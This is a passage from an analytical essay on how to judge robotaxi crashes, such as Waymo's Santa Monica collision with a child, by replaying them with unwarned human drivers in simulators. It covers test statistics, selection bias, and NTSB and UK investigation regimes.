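The table also gives reason to doubt the response times. In the published studies, drivers took an average of about 1.1 seconds to brake for an unexpected object, which matches only the last row. If the girl appeared 5 metres ahead, a car at 17 mph would have reached her in under 0.7 seconds, and most people would have hit her without braking. In that case, Waymo's model overestimated the human driver, and the company understated its car's advantage over a human driving at the same speed. Waymo could settle this by publishing how far ahead the girl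 appeared and the model's response time.

### Where the replay should begin

Waymo's comparison with a human "in this same situation" assumes the human has the robotaxi's speed and position, so it tests only reactions. A replay that started on Pearl Street, before the turn, would also test how cautiously people drive past the queue.

Koopman wants the earlier driving judged too. He says a young child running out at school drop-off time is not unusual, and he told Axios that a careful driver might have taken another route. He also points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

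NHTSA is asking a similar question. Its investigation covers whether the robotaxi "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the presence of children. In questions reproduced in Waymo's reply, the agency asked for video of the 30 seconds before the contact, the path the software was planning and the movements it predicted for other people. NHTSA also asked how Waymo determines the speed limit in a school zone, and requested any simulations the company has run.

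Thirty seconds is a sensible period for this crash. The girl crossed between the fourth and fifth vehicles from the intersection, so the robotaxi was probably only about 30 metres past the corner when it hit her. At 17 mph, it would cover that distance in about four seconds. Its speed was well below the 25 mph limit, which doesn't fit Koopman's description of a computer that "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit", but it may have been going slowly because it was still speeding up after the turn rather than out of caution. Its speed record and planned path could show whether it was going to stay at 17 mph or speed up to 25.

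They could also show whether it obeyed the lower limit. The NTSB's preliminary facts don't include its speed at the end of the 15 mph zone. It could have reached 17 mph before braking by accelerating gently from 15 mph over the next 40 feet, so its speed at the crash doesn't imply that it had been speeding.

There are two good replies to Koopman. One is that with an earlier start, the car and the girl might never meet. A driver who covers the 30 metres at 12 mph instead of 17 arrives more than a second and a half later. The girl was running from the car's left and was near its right headlight when it hit her, so she was almost out of its way. Most slower drivers would have arrived after she had cleared their path, however badly they reacted. A faster driver could have missed her too, since someone at 25 mph would have arrived about half a second before the robotaxi did, when she may only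 just have been reaching the car's path.

If investigators instead time the simulated girl's run to the car's approach, the result depends on the rule they choose. If she appears when the car is the same distance away as in the real crash, the driver going 12 mph stops before reaching her. If she appears when the car is the same number of seconds away, the slower car is closer to her and the driver hits her at about 9 mph, which is worse than the robotaxi did.

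If the video shows the girl looked toward the robotaxi, investigators would have a reason to prefer the time-based rule. If she ran without looking, it would be fairer to test several distances and report the results for each.

The other reply is that real drivers may not slow down as much as the critics suppose. Billy Riggs, who directs an automated vehicle research program at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many humans in a school zone, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. In the calculation above, a driver going 25 mph reaches the girl's position before starting to brake.

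Riggs offered no measurements in the article, but his point is plausible even for drivers who aren't speeding. A driver who accelerates from a standstill at a relaxed 1 metre per second squared reaches 17 mph in 29 metres and 20 mph in 40. An unhurried parent pulling away from the stop sign could easily have been going as fast as the robotaxi. But that parent would have seen the queue and the children while turning the corner, and might have barely touched the accelerator.

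This reply is a good answer to the claim that most people would have avoided the girl. It is much weaker against the claim that a careful and competent driver would have avoided her, since many drivers may be careless. Koopman is right that Waymo's comparison can't show whether its car was going too fast, but he has not shown that it was, because nobody has measured how fast careful people drive on that street at drop-off time.

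### An experiment that could settle it

Investigators could measure both caution and reactions by putting two groups of unwarned drivers on the same simulated street, with the queue of five vehicles, the crossing guard and the other children. They would first check that the robotaxi's recorded inputs reproduced the impact.

Drivers in one group would start on Pearl Street and choose their own speed. To give them a reason to turn onto 24th Street without mentioning safety, the investigators could tell them that they had just dropped off a passenger and were going to pick up another. The girl would run out from behind the Suburban when the car reached the distance taken from the robotaxi's log, corrected for what a person in the driver's seat could see. The investigators would record each driver's speed at that moment, response time, and any impact speed.

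The other group would make the same trip but hold 17 mph along 24th Street, perhaps with a tone that sounded whenever they strayed. The investigators could present this as a study of energy use. These drivers would be in the situation that Waymo modeled, so their impact speeds would directly test the 14 mph estimate. The instruction might distract them a little, so the investigators could compare their response times with those of drivers in the free group who happened to arrive at about 17 mph.

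If drivers held at 17 mph mostly hit the girl at around 14 mph, while drivers who choose their own speed mostly arrive at 12 mph or less and stop, then Waymo is right about reactions, because the robotaxi braked better than a person would have. But Koopman is also right about caution, because the robotaxi approached faster than most people would. If drivers who choose their own speed mostly arrive at 17 mph or more and hit her harder than the robotaxi did, then the robotaxi did better than ordinary attentive drivers, even when their choice of speed is taken into account. Testing a group of driving examiners could show whether it also did better than careful drivers.

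Many drivers whose speed is held at 17 mph might not brake before reaching her. If so, either the model overestimated human drivers or the reconstruction placed her too close to the car.

The investigators would also need speeds from the real street to compare with the speeds people chose in the simulator. They could measure how fast cars pass the queue on 24th Street on several school mornings, counting only those that have just turned from Pearl Street. This would be cheap and could be done before anyone builds a simulator. The criticism of Waymo's comparison becomes much stronger if nearly everybody passes at 10 to 12 mph, but if most pass at 20 mph, Waymo has a good answer to the claim that an ordinary driver would have avoided the crash.

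Some drivers may well creep past the queue at 10 mph while others accelerate toward 25. The investigators could then report what share did better than the robotaxi, but they would need enough drivers to estimate that share with some confidence.

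## How many drivers, and which crashes, make a fair test?

If 70% of attentive people would have done better than an automated vehicle in a particular crash, a test with about 50 unwarned drivers will usually show that most people would have. If the true figure is 60%, the test needs about 200 drivers. Replaying only the vehicle's crashes can't show that it is less safe in general, however many drivers take part, because that leaves out every conflict the vehicle handled well.

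### What 40 drivers can show

In the simulator, 8 of the 15 attempts to return Flight 1549 to a runway succeeded. Another 15 attempts by equally good pilots might easily have produced 6 or 10 successes. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that contains the true success rate at least 95% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact version for a proportion, contains every rate that a statistical test would not reject given the result, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013).

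| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 attempts succeed | 53% | 27% to 79% |
| 6 of 40 drivers collide | 15% | 6% to 30% |
| 20 of 40 drivers collide | 50% | 34% to 66% |
| 100 of 200 drivers collide | 50% | 43% to 57% |

The interval for Flight 1549 is probably too narrow because the calculation treats attempts by the same pilot as independent.

Even if none of 30 drivers collides, the true collision rate could still be near 10%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule of three, a shortcut that drug safety researchers use for such cases. If an event happens to none of *n* people, the upper limit for its rate is about 3/*n*. The usual approximate formula would give these 30 drivers a confidence interval of 0% to 0%, which is absurd. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* recommends exact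 intervals whenever events are few or absent.

Investigators could decide in advance to call the vehicle worse than most people only if the whole interval for the share of drivers who did better than the vehicle lies above 50%. With 40 drivers, at least 27 would have to do better. If 13 or fewer did, investigators could conclude that most people would not have done better, and any number from 14 to 26 would leave the question open. The closer the true share is to 50%, the more drivers they need.

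| True share of people who would do better than the vehicle | Drivers needed for an 80% chance of showing that it is a majority |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 12 |
| 80% | About 20 |
| 70% | About 50 |
| 60% | About 200 |

If the true share is 60%, a test with 40 drivers has only about a one-in-five chance of showing a majority.

Each driver can be surprised only once, so 200 responses require 200 drivers. At an hour each, they would occupy a simulator for five working weeks.

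Investigators can learn more from the same number of drivers by varying the crash between them. For example, the pedestrian could step out 16, 19, 22 or 25 metres ahead, with 10 drivers at each distance, instead of 20 metres ahead of all 40. A curve fitted to the results would estimate the collision rate at every distance in that range, which helps if the reconstructed distance might be wrong by a metre. This requires the extra assumption that the collision rate changes smoothly with distance.

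### Three rules for calling the vehicle worse

"Worse than an attentive human" could mean at least three things that investigators can test:

- Majority rule: the vehicle collided, and most drivers avoid the crash.
- Median-speed rule: the vehicle's impact speed was above the drivers' median, counting a driver who avoids the crash as zero.
- Injury rule: the estimated risk of serious injury was above a set percentile of the drivers' results, such as the 75th.

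The rules can disagree, as these three invented crashes show. Each has 40 human drivers, and the table takes their results at face value.

| Human drivers | Automated vehicle | Majority rule | Median-speed rule | Injury rule (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 stop, 2 hit at 20 mph | Hits at 10 mph | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| 4 stop, 32 hit at 10 mph, 4 hit at 25 mph | Hits at 20 mph | Not worse | Worse | Worse |
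| 28 stop, 12 hit at 25 mph | Hits at 3 mph | Worse | Worse | Not worse |

If most drivers stop in time, their median impact speed is zero, so the vehicle's impact speed in any collision is above the median. The median-speed rule therefore flags every crash that the majority rule does. It also flags crashes like the one in the middle row, which few drivers avoided but most made much less severe than the vehicle did.

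The crash in the bottom row is harder to judge. Most drivers did better than the vehicle, but a pedestrian would probably rather be hit at 3 mph for certain than face a 30% chance of being hit at 25 mph. The injury rule seems to give the sensible answer, but it would give the same answer if the vehicle had hit the pedestrian at 24 mph. Comparing the vehicle's injury risk with the drivers' average would distinguish the two cases.

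For a single crash, the median-speed rule seems the best test of whether most attentive people would have done better, as long as investigators also report the average injury risk. If every driver hits the same person in the same way, injury risk rises with speed, so a rule based on median injury risk would give the same result as the median-speed rule. Investigators need to know the injury risk when the collisions differ, for example when one driver brakes too late and another swerves into an oncoming car.

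Waymo's *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of more than 13,000 simulated scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, which the company's system passed. To pass, the system had to have no more collisions than NIEON, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury, in each of 35 groups of similar conflicts. It also had to meet both criteria across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all those with pedestrians and cyclists.

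Grouping the scenarios keeps good results with cars from hiding bad ones with cyclists. Waymo did not require its system to beat the NIEON model in every scenario, partly because the model has an unfair advantage. The test credits the model with whichever of its braking and swerving options works best, while a human driver has to choose one.

Waymo can make the pass mark stricter by shortening the model's response times, which Kusano and colleagues compare to choosing a different percentile of the human population. They used a stricter setting for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. But a response-time percentile doesn't measure approach speed.

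### Why to record impact speed as well as collisions

Recording only whether each driver collides discards much of what the test measured. In the middle row of the table, 36 of 40 drivers collided, so by that measure the vehicle did the same as nearly all of the drivers. But their impact speeds show that it did worse than 36 of them.

Comparing impact severity can also show a difference with fewer cases. When Waymo replayed fatal crashes, its system avoided two collisions that NIEON did not, and NIEON avoided none that the system did not. If the two were equally good, a result that one-sided would happen half the time. But Scanlon and colleagues also found that the system had the lower injury risk in all six conflicts where either the system or NIEON collided. If the two were equally good, that would happen only about 3% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because all six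 conflicts were of the same kind.

Counting collisions can make a more cautious system look worse. Kusano and colleagues compared a new software release with the previous one in scenarios where a pedestrian crossed in front of the car. The old release braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder but had more simulated collisions. The researchers considered the new behavior more conservative, and the new release still met the pass mark.

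Investigators have to estimate injury risk from impact speed and other details, which adds error. Waymo's test counts a collision as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of serious injury is at least 5% in a collision between vehicles, 10% for an adult pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist, or 1.5% for a child pedestrian. The cut-off is lower for children because the injury estimates did not account for a pedestrian's age. With a cut-off of 10%, a system that raised the risk to adult pedestrians from 1% to 9% in every scenario would add no serious-injury events to the count, so investigators should compare the probabilities directly.

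### Running the automated system more than once

The human drivers in a replay produce a spread of results, but the crash provides only one result for the automated vehicle, and that result may have been bad luck. If the pedestrian had started crossing a twentieth of a second later, or a sensor had detected them one frame sooner, the vehicle might have stopped in time with the same software.

Investigators should therefore run the system through the reconstruction many times, with small changes to the pedestrian's timing, the road's grip and the sensor noise. *Optimal subsampling designs* (2023) uses a dataset of this kind to assess automatic emergency braking. Each entry is a variation on a real crash and records whether there was a collision, the impact speed and the injury risk, both with the braking system and with manual driving.

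Software can also produce different results from identical inputs, because messages between its parts may arrive in a different order. Waymo ran its whole test about 10 times with the same software. In 95% of cases, the number of collisions in a group of scenarios changed by no more than 1.5% of the group's size, or six collisions in a group of 400. This is small enough for comparing totals, but a disputed crash may well be one of the borderline scenarios whose outcome changes.

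With 1,000 runs of the system and 40 drivers, investigators can pair every run with every driver and calculate how often the system hits harder than the driver. If it does so in 80% of pairs, the failure was probably typical of the software. The extra runs don't reduce the uncertainty about human drivers, which depends on the 40 who were tested.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) cautions that such simulations predict what could have happened, but not exactly what would have happened. It suggests giving each event a range of possible outcomes, each with a probability, to allow for the different ways people might behave.

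### Why a driver looks bad in its own crashes

Suppose that human drivers and an automated system each face the same 1,000 conflicts. The numbers are invented.

| | System collides | System avoids a collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human collides | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Human avoids a collision | 15 | 935 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The system collides in 20 of the 1,000 conflicts (2%) and the humans in 50 (5%), so the system is much better at avoiding collisions. But if investigators replay only the system's 20 crashes, humans avoid 15 of them (75%), and the system looks worse than the humans. Replaying only the 50 human crashes makes the system look even better than it is, because it avoids 45 of them (90%).

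The same thing would happen with two equally good drivers. If each collided in 50 of the conflicts, and five of those conflicts were the same for both, each would avoid 90% of the other's crashes. Testing only on one driver's crashes selects the occasions when that driver did badly, so anybody else will tend to look better.

A related problem, which epidemiologists call collider bias, can arise when cases enter a dataset because of the outcome researchers want to explain. *Magnitude of selection bias in road safety epidemiology, a primer* (2018) notes that road safety data usually exist only because there was an accident, often a severe one.

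Both kinds of selection affect the debate about automated vehicles. News reports and official investigations tend to start with crashes involving automated vehicles, while Waymo's simulations in Chandler started with fatal crashes involving human drivers. Comparing Waymo's system with the original drivers would have been very unfair to those drivers. NIEON was a fairer comparison because, like Waymo's system, it had not been in the original crashes.

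Replaying both sets of crashes can recover the ratio of the system's collision rate to the human rate. In the example, the system collides in 10% of the human crashes, and humans collide in 25% of the system's. Dividing 10% by 25% gives 0.4, which matches the ratio of the system's 20 crashes to the humans' 50. But this works only if both sets come from the same pool of conflicts, and the estimate depends on just five crashes that appear in both sets. To find the rates themselves, investigators need a sample of all the conflicts, including those in which nobody collided.

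### How to sample conflicts

A simple random sample of 100 of the 1,000 conflicts would be inefficient, because investigators would expect only five human collisions and two by the system. They can do better with importance sampling, which means choosing dangerous conflicts more often and correcting for this afterwards. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) does this by simulating a lead vehicle that behaves differently from real ones, then adjusting the results to estimate the real-world crash rate.

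For example, suppose 100 of the 1,000 conflicts are severe and account for 40 of the 50 human collisions. Investigators could test half of the severe conflicts and a tenth of the other 900, with one driver in each of the 140 conflicts. They would expect 20 collisions in the severe conflicts and one in the rest. The raw collision rate would be 15%, three times too high. Counting each severe conflict twice and each of the others 10 times restores the correct figure of 50 in 1,000. One more collision in the milder group, just by chance, would raise the estimate to 60.

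Investigators need many drivers in the same conflict to judge one crash, but they can estimate an overall collision rate better by giving each driver a different conflict. If 1,000 people each drove one of the 1,000 conflicts and 50 collided, the confidence interval for their collision rate would run from 3.7% to 6.5%, well above the system's 2%.

Recordings of ordinary driving can supply conflicts that ended without a crash. *Harnessing Ambient Sensing & Naturalistic Driving Systems* (2020) analyzed 1,877 crashes and 6,881 near-crashes from the same American study of volunteers' cars that Olleja and colleagues used, along with 32,721 samples of normal driving. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) adds near-crashes to a crash dataset because a near-crash can easily become a crash if the driver behind reacts more slowly or brakes less hard. It weights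 them so that they don't change the overall mix of crashes.

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues on statistical grounds for counting near-misses along with crashes. The relative error of an estimated crash rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of crashes, so 50 crashes give an error of about 14%. Adding 450 near-misses would reduce it to about 4.5%. But the smaller error applies to the combined rate of crashes and near-misses. It helps in comparing an ADS with people only if near-misses turn into crashes equally often for both, which they may not if the ADS routinely leaves smaller gaps or brakes more sharply.

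How researchers find near-crashes also matters. The American study identified them mainly from signs such as hard braking. Olleja and colleagues point out that this method omits drivers who saw the danger early and slowed gently, as well as drivers who never noticed it but did not crash. They think the first group is larger, so the recorded drivers are probably less safe than average. A fairer trigger would depend only on what the other road user did, such as moving into the car's path less than three seconds ahead.

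Wimmer and colleagues note that creating variations of a crash increases the number of simulations but does not make the original cases more representative.

Waymo's 13,000 scenarios are not a random sample of conflicts either. The company did not weight them by how often they occur, so the results do not give a crash rate. It also avoided adding many scenarios in which the NIEON model would easily avoid a collision or could not avoid one, since these do little to distinguish better drivers from worse ones. It checked that the remaining scenarios did distinguish them by varying the model's response time and testing whether the collision rate changed significantly.

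That tests reactions efficiently, but an automated vehicle may fail in situations any person would find easy, and a test with few easy scenarios could miss those failures. Kusano and colleagues say Waymo looks for them in other ways. The company also reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on occasions when test drivers had taken over. It found 106 of a kind not yet in its collection, many involving vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways, and added scenarios to cover them.

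Even a perfect sample of conflicts leaves out how often each driver gets into one:

crashes per mile = conflicts per mile × collisions per conflict.

If the system collides in 2% of its conflicts and people collide in 5% of theirs, but the system gets into three times as many conflicts per mile as people do, it crashes 20% more often per mile.

### What a single replay can establish

Suppose 38 of 40 unwarned drivers avoid a pedestrian whom an automated vehicle hit. The confidence interval for the share who avoid the crash runs from 83% to 99%, so investigators can say that the system failed where most people would not have. If the system also hits the pedestrian in nearly all of its re-runs, it would probably hit the pedestrian again in that situation. This would be a good reason to fix the software, even if the situation is rare.

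If 38 of 40 drivers avoided a crash when it was replayed in a simulator, that would not show that the automated system is less safe than human drivers. Showing that would take crash rates like those in the IIHS study. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), which covers more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. A fleet with that record could still have a crash that 38 of 40 people would have avoided. Likewise, a replay in which the vehicle did better than all 40 drivers would not show that its fleet is safer.

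Replaying several crashes can show where a system is weak. If people avoid most of the crashes where the system hit a cyclist but few of those where it hit a car, engineers should look at how it handles cyclists. To tell whether the system endangers cyclists more than human drivers do, they would still need to compare how often each hits cyclists per mile.

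## Who should run the tests, and what should the results decide?

An independent investigator should run the tests. The company should supply data and expertise but take no part in the verdict. Air crash investigations have worked roughly this way for decades. After a robotaxi crash, the company usually holds the logs, the video and the only simulator that can run its software, and it can publish its own comparison with a human driver before anyone outside the company has seen the evidence.

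Some decisions need stronger evidence than others. Engineers can start looking for a fault after a single worrying replay, but a regulator would need much stronger evidence to take a whole fleet off the road.

### How the NTSB works with the companies it investigates

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 in other kinds of transport, according to NTSB's *The Party System*. To manage this workload, it admits outside organizations to its investigations as parties. Under this system, Airbus, US Airways and the pilots' union had members in the group that ran the Flight 1549 simulator tests.

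Parties to an NTSB investigation contribute technical experts, who report to the NTSB. Lawyers can't represent a party, and only the FAA has an automatic right to take part. The parties check the investigators' factual reports for accuracy before the NTSB puts them in a public docket. Parties can also propose causes and recommendations, but they don't help with the analysis or write the final report. The Board's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the probable cause, according to NTSB (2024).

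The rules also stop the parties from controlling the evidence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an airline must preserve the flight recorders and its records of the accident until the Board takes or releases them. The Board can subpoena documents and witnesses, and it alone decides how and when to test the evidence. A party can lose its place in the investigation if it withholds information, and if it reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must give the Board the findings. A robotaxi company's simulations of its own crash might not count as such a review, so investigators should ask for them explicitly.

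This arrangement let investigators use simulators at Airbus, Boeing and Douglas without leaving the conclusions to the manufacturers. But it favors organizations with technical staff. *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, from AOPA, an association of American private pilots, points out that manufacturers get access to the investigation while pilots and their families rarely do.

In airline accident investigations, a union can provide some balance to the companies involved. The NTSB says that parties to its investigations have included the Air Line Pilots Association and several railroad unions, as well as companies such as GE Aviation. A robotaxi has no driver for a union to represent, and Waymo is both the developer and the operator. According to the NTSB, the parties to the Santa Monica investigation are Waymo and the city's police department. The girl's family probably could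 not join, because the rules limit party status to organizations that can provide technical staff and exclude anyone who represents claimants. The Board could partly correct this imbalance by hiring its own specialists in human driving to design the replay.

### Why the Board's conclusions stay out of damages suits

The bar on using Board reports in damages suits dates from a compromise in 1934. Jill Dahlmann Rosa, a trial lawyer at the US Department of Justice, describes its origins in *Federal Accident Investigations* (2018). From 1926, the Department of Commerce had to investigate air crashes while also promoting the airlines. It published a few reports that named the airlines, then stopped when the industry complained. Officials feared that lawyers would use the reports to sue and that pilots would stop talking to investigators, who had no power to make them talk.

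The secrecy became hard to defend after a 1931 plane crash killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach. Congress then required a public report on the probable cause of every fatal accident and gave investigators the power to subpoena witnesses. In return, it barred the use of the reports as evidence in court.

The U.S. Code now allows "no part" of a Board report to be used in a suit for damages arising from the accident. Courts have nevertheless long admitted the investigators' factual reports and excluded only the Board's view of the cause. Separating the two has become harder since the NTSB began putting the facts and the cause in one document. Rosa describes two cases in which judges kept out material from combined reports. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* reports that a federal court in Washington state struck out a Board report and parts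 of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

Investigators who replay a robotaxi crash should publish their measurements separately from their conclusions. A court might admit a factual report that 31 of 40 unwarned drivers stopped in time, but it would probably exclude the Board's opinion that a competent driver would have avoided the collision.

### Who has the evidence after a robotaxi crash

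American regulators learn about many robotaxi crashes from the companies. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies if the automated driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The company must report within five days if someone died or went to the hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployed or a vehicle needed towing. Many lesser crashes go into a monthly report. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

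These reports consist of a form and a written narrative, which are not enough to rebuild a crash. NHTSA can demand more by sending a company specific questions, as it did after the Santa Monica collision, but this does not give the public the evidence.

NHTSA publishes most of the form, but companies can ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a narrative from Atlanta in September 2026, with the day and the street names blanked out. A car ran into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light, so there is little to dispute. In a disputed crash, an outsider would need the street names to know which street to rebuild in the simulator.

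Investigators need the recordings because a company's account can leave out the most important part. Aleksandar Bauranov writes in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology, summer 2026) that Cruise's report on the San Francisco crash omitted the dragging. The omission was one reason the company lost its operating permit.

A company can also describe a crash accurately and still be wrong about whose fault it was. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman describes two robotaxis that hit the same vehicle during a single tow. The company blamed the way the tow truck was pulling the vehicle, but later issued a recall to fix the problem. Koopman says nobody should trust how a company assigns blame without a qualified, transparent and independent review, and that no system routinely provides one.

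In 2021, an international group of researchers and industry experts proposed that autonomous systems carry black boxes and that companies publish the data for independent analysts to study (Stanford HAI, *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?*, 2021). Robotaxis already record far more than an ordinary car does, so the main missing step is publishing the data.

### Britain's planned inspectors

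Britain plans to have specialist inspectors, whom the transport secretary must appoint under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. They may investigate incidents that caused harm or could have caused it. Their job is to find causes, and they are not allowed to determine blame or liability.

The inspectors can demand information, search premises (normally with a warrant) and seize equipment if copying it would not be enough. They can insist on interviewing a witness before the police do. Anyone who obstructs or knowingly misleads them can go to prison for up to two years. These powers should be ample for obtaining a robotaxi's logs, at least from a company that keeps them in Britain.

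A separate regulator would decide on penalties. The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* proposes a "firewall" to keep the inspectors' evidence from this regulator. Companies might then be more candid with the inspectors, although both bodies may have to collect some of the same data. The inspectors' recommendations would not be binding.

The Act leaves open two choices that matter for replays: the transport secretary can decide by regulation whether courts can use the inspectors' reports and whether inspectors can appoint outsiders to help investigate. If outsiders are allowed, a university with a good driving simulator could run the tests. The regulations also need to protect the inspectors' independence, because inspectors will be civil servants appointed by the same minister who authorizes the vehicles. In June 2026, the Department for Transport still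 listed the investigation function as part of a planned framework.

### The case for investigating robotaxis like aircraft

The NTSB already investigates some robotaxi incidents, including one without a collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was loading students, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Bauranov wants every company to be required to apply the lessons of such investigations.

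His main complaint is that the same failures keep happening. Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning and tried to pull over. The barrier had hooked onto the car, so the car pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles. Both cars moved after an impact when they should have stayed still.

Bauranov contrasts this with what followed the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Airline pilots around the world had to train for stalls at high altitude, Airbus replaced the speed probes on all its A330s and A340s, and other manufacturers tested their own sensors in icy conditions. For automated vehicles, he proposes:

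- a common way of classifying incidents and dangerous behavior
- NHTSA orders that require every company to test for a dangerous behavior once one company's vehicle has shown it, and to prove that its own fleet is free of it
- reporting of near misses, emergency braking and remote takeovers as well as crashes
- independent public analysis of selected serious incidents.

His goal is "zero repeats". Some evidence suggests that companies repeat one another's mistakes, but he gives no rates, and incidents that look similar can have different causes. His proposed orders would still be useful, because investigators who have rebuilt one company's crash could ask other companies to run their systems through it.

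### Cost, secrecy and software that has already changed

Finding the wreck of Flight 447 took two years and an estimated $40 million. A robotaxi's recordings are available almost immediately, so rebuilding its crash should be much cheaper. Staff may be scarcer than money, since NHTSA lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025, according to Bauranov.

Investigators could not replay every crash. At the rate in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars would have about 128 police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles, and testing each one with 40 drivers would take more than 5,000 people. Most would not need a replay. In about a fifth, for example, another vehicle would have rear-ended the robotaxi. Investigators could reserve human drivers for serious or recurring crashes whose outcome plausibly depended on how the robotaxi drove.

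Trade secrets are less of an obstacle than they seem, because people can drive a replay without anyone seeing the company's code. Investigators need the vehicle's movements, its recordings and the positions of everyone nearby. Re-running the ADS does require the company's software, but the company could run it on its own computers while investigators choose the scenarios and watch. The scenarios should include variations the company has not seen. US rules also let the NTSB publish confidential commercial information if needed to support a key finding, after giving the company at least 10 days' notice.

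The hardest objection to answer is that the software may have changed by the time the report appears, which could make an investigation of the old version look pointless. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, and Waymo said it had updated every affected car by mid-November. But most of the incidents NHTSA is now reviewing happened after the update, according to Claims Journal. In November 2026, the agency opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix worked.

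Companies should have to preserve the exact software, maps and settings from a serious crash, as airlines have to preserve flight recorders. Investigators could then run the old and new versions of the software through the same reconstruction. If the car hits a pedestrian in 90% of runs with the old version and 5% with the new one, the update has probably helped in that situation. If the rate is 90% with both, an investigation of the old software is still relevant to the cars on the road.

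### How strong the evidence must be

Engineers may not need human drivers to find a design fault. A vehicle that drags someone has a fault whatever a person would have done. In less obvious cases, if even one unwarned driver stops in time in the simulator, engineers have reason to look for what the system missed, and a mistaken suspicion wastes only some engineering time. They need stronger evidence before changing the software, because a change that makes the vehicle brake sooner for one pedestrian could also make it brake needlessly for hundreds of others.

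A recall requires a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. Showing that most people would have avoided one crash does not by itself prove such a defect. Waymo's school-bus recall did not depend on any replay. School officials had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and passing a school bus with flashing red lights is illegal for human drivers too. A replay would be more useful where the rules are vague, for example about how fast to pass a line of cars near a school. Even then, the regulator should want to see the same failure in many variations of the crash or in several real incidents.

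Suspending a permit needs the most evidence, because it can put people back into more dangerous vehicles. Suppose a fleet with Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study drives 10 million miles a month. Average human drivers would be expected to have about 28 more police-reportable crashes over the same miles. A regulator that suspects the vehicles drive poorly near schools could require lower speeds there instead of stopping the whole fleet. If the company has hidden evidence, the regulator can reasonably act faster, because it can no longer rely on the company's other safety claims.

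The British regulator plans to consider how severe an incident was, what caused it, whether it had happened before and whether the company had previously broken the rules. The regulator does not list a comparison with human drivers among these factors, although it could take one into account. Such a comparison would be most useful for understanding the cause.

In a civil claim, the injured person generally has to show that their case is more likely true than not. The court decides what counts as reasonable care, so they don't automatically win if more than half of the test drivers stop. A replay can give more direct evidence about causation. If the injured person argues that the robotaxi should have been going 20 mph instead of 25, investigators can replay the crash at 20 and see whether the robotaxi still hits the pedestrian.

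Both sides would need the data and a chance to challenge the simulator. Rosa warns that courts can exclude experts who rely on an official investigation without doing their own analysis. A second replay could cost more than a minor injury claim is worth, so people with such claims may have to rely on whatever factual results the investigators publish.

Public explanations have no formal standard of proof, so companies can easily say too much. Waymo could responsibly report its car's speed within days of the Santa Monica collision because it had measured that speed. Its estimate for a human driver came from a model whose inputs it didn't publish, so nobody else could check the estimate. Companies should publish the inputs with such an estimate, or withhold the estimate until they can.

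### Single crashes and total harm

A reader of Koopman's newsletter asked him whether people should accept automated vehicles that drive worse than humans in a few rare situations if they greatly reduced deaths and injuries overall. The reader wanted Waymo to fix its problems with school buses, but thought policy should favor whatever saves the most lives.

Koopman conceded that judging robotaxis crash by crash may not be best "on a purely utilitarian basis", but said it is what society will demand. He also thinks it will take years to learn the overall effect on safety.

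Waymo's cars have been involved in too few deaths to show whether their death rate is above or below the national one. Bauranov reports that Waymo had driven 200 million miles with two deaths by February 2026, and that the US rate in 2025 was 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. With only two deaths, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about a ninth of the US rate to more than three times that rate. The evidence about injuries is much stronger, and it favors Waymo.

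The reader's argument seems right for deciding whether robotaxis should be on the road. But a low total of deaths and injuries is a poor reason not to fix a known fault when the company can do so and keep the fleet running. Koopman similarly says that safety needs several measures at once, and that robotaxis should not have a high rate of negligent crashes even if total harm falls.

His prediction about the public may also be right, but that doesn't determine what regulators should do. If people judge robotaxis by individual crashes, independent replays would at least give them better evidence than a police chief's impression or a company's blog post.

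### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

When air investigators put other pilots in a simulator, they are comparing people with similar eyes, reflexes and training. If most of them make the same mistake, the investigators have good reason to change the procedure or the warnings. An ADS doesn't share a human driver's limits, so knowing that people would also have crashed is little help in judging whether its design is good.

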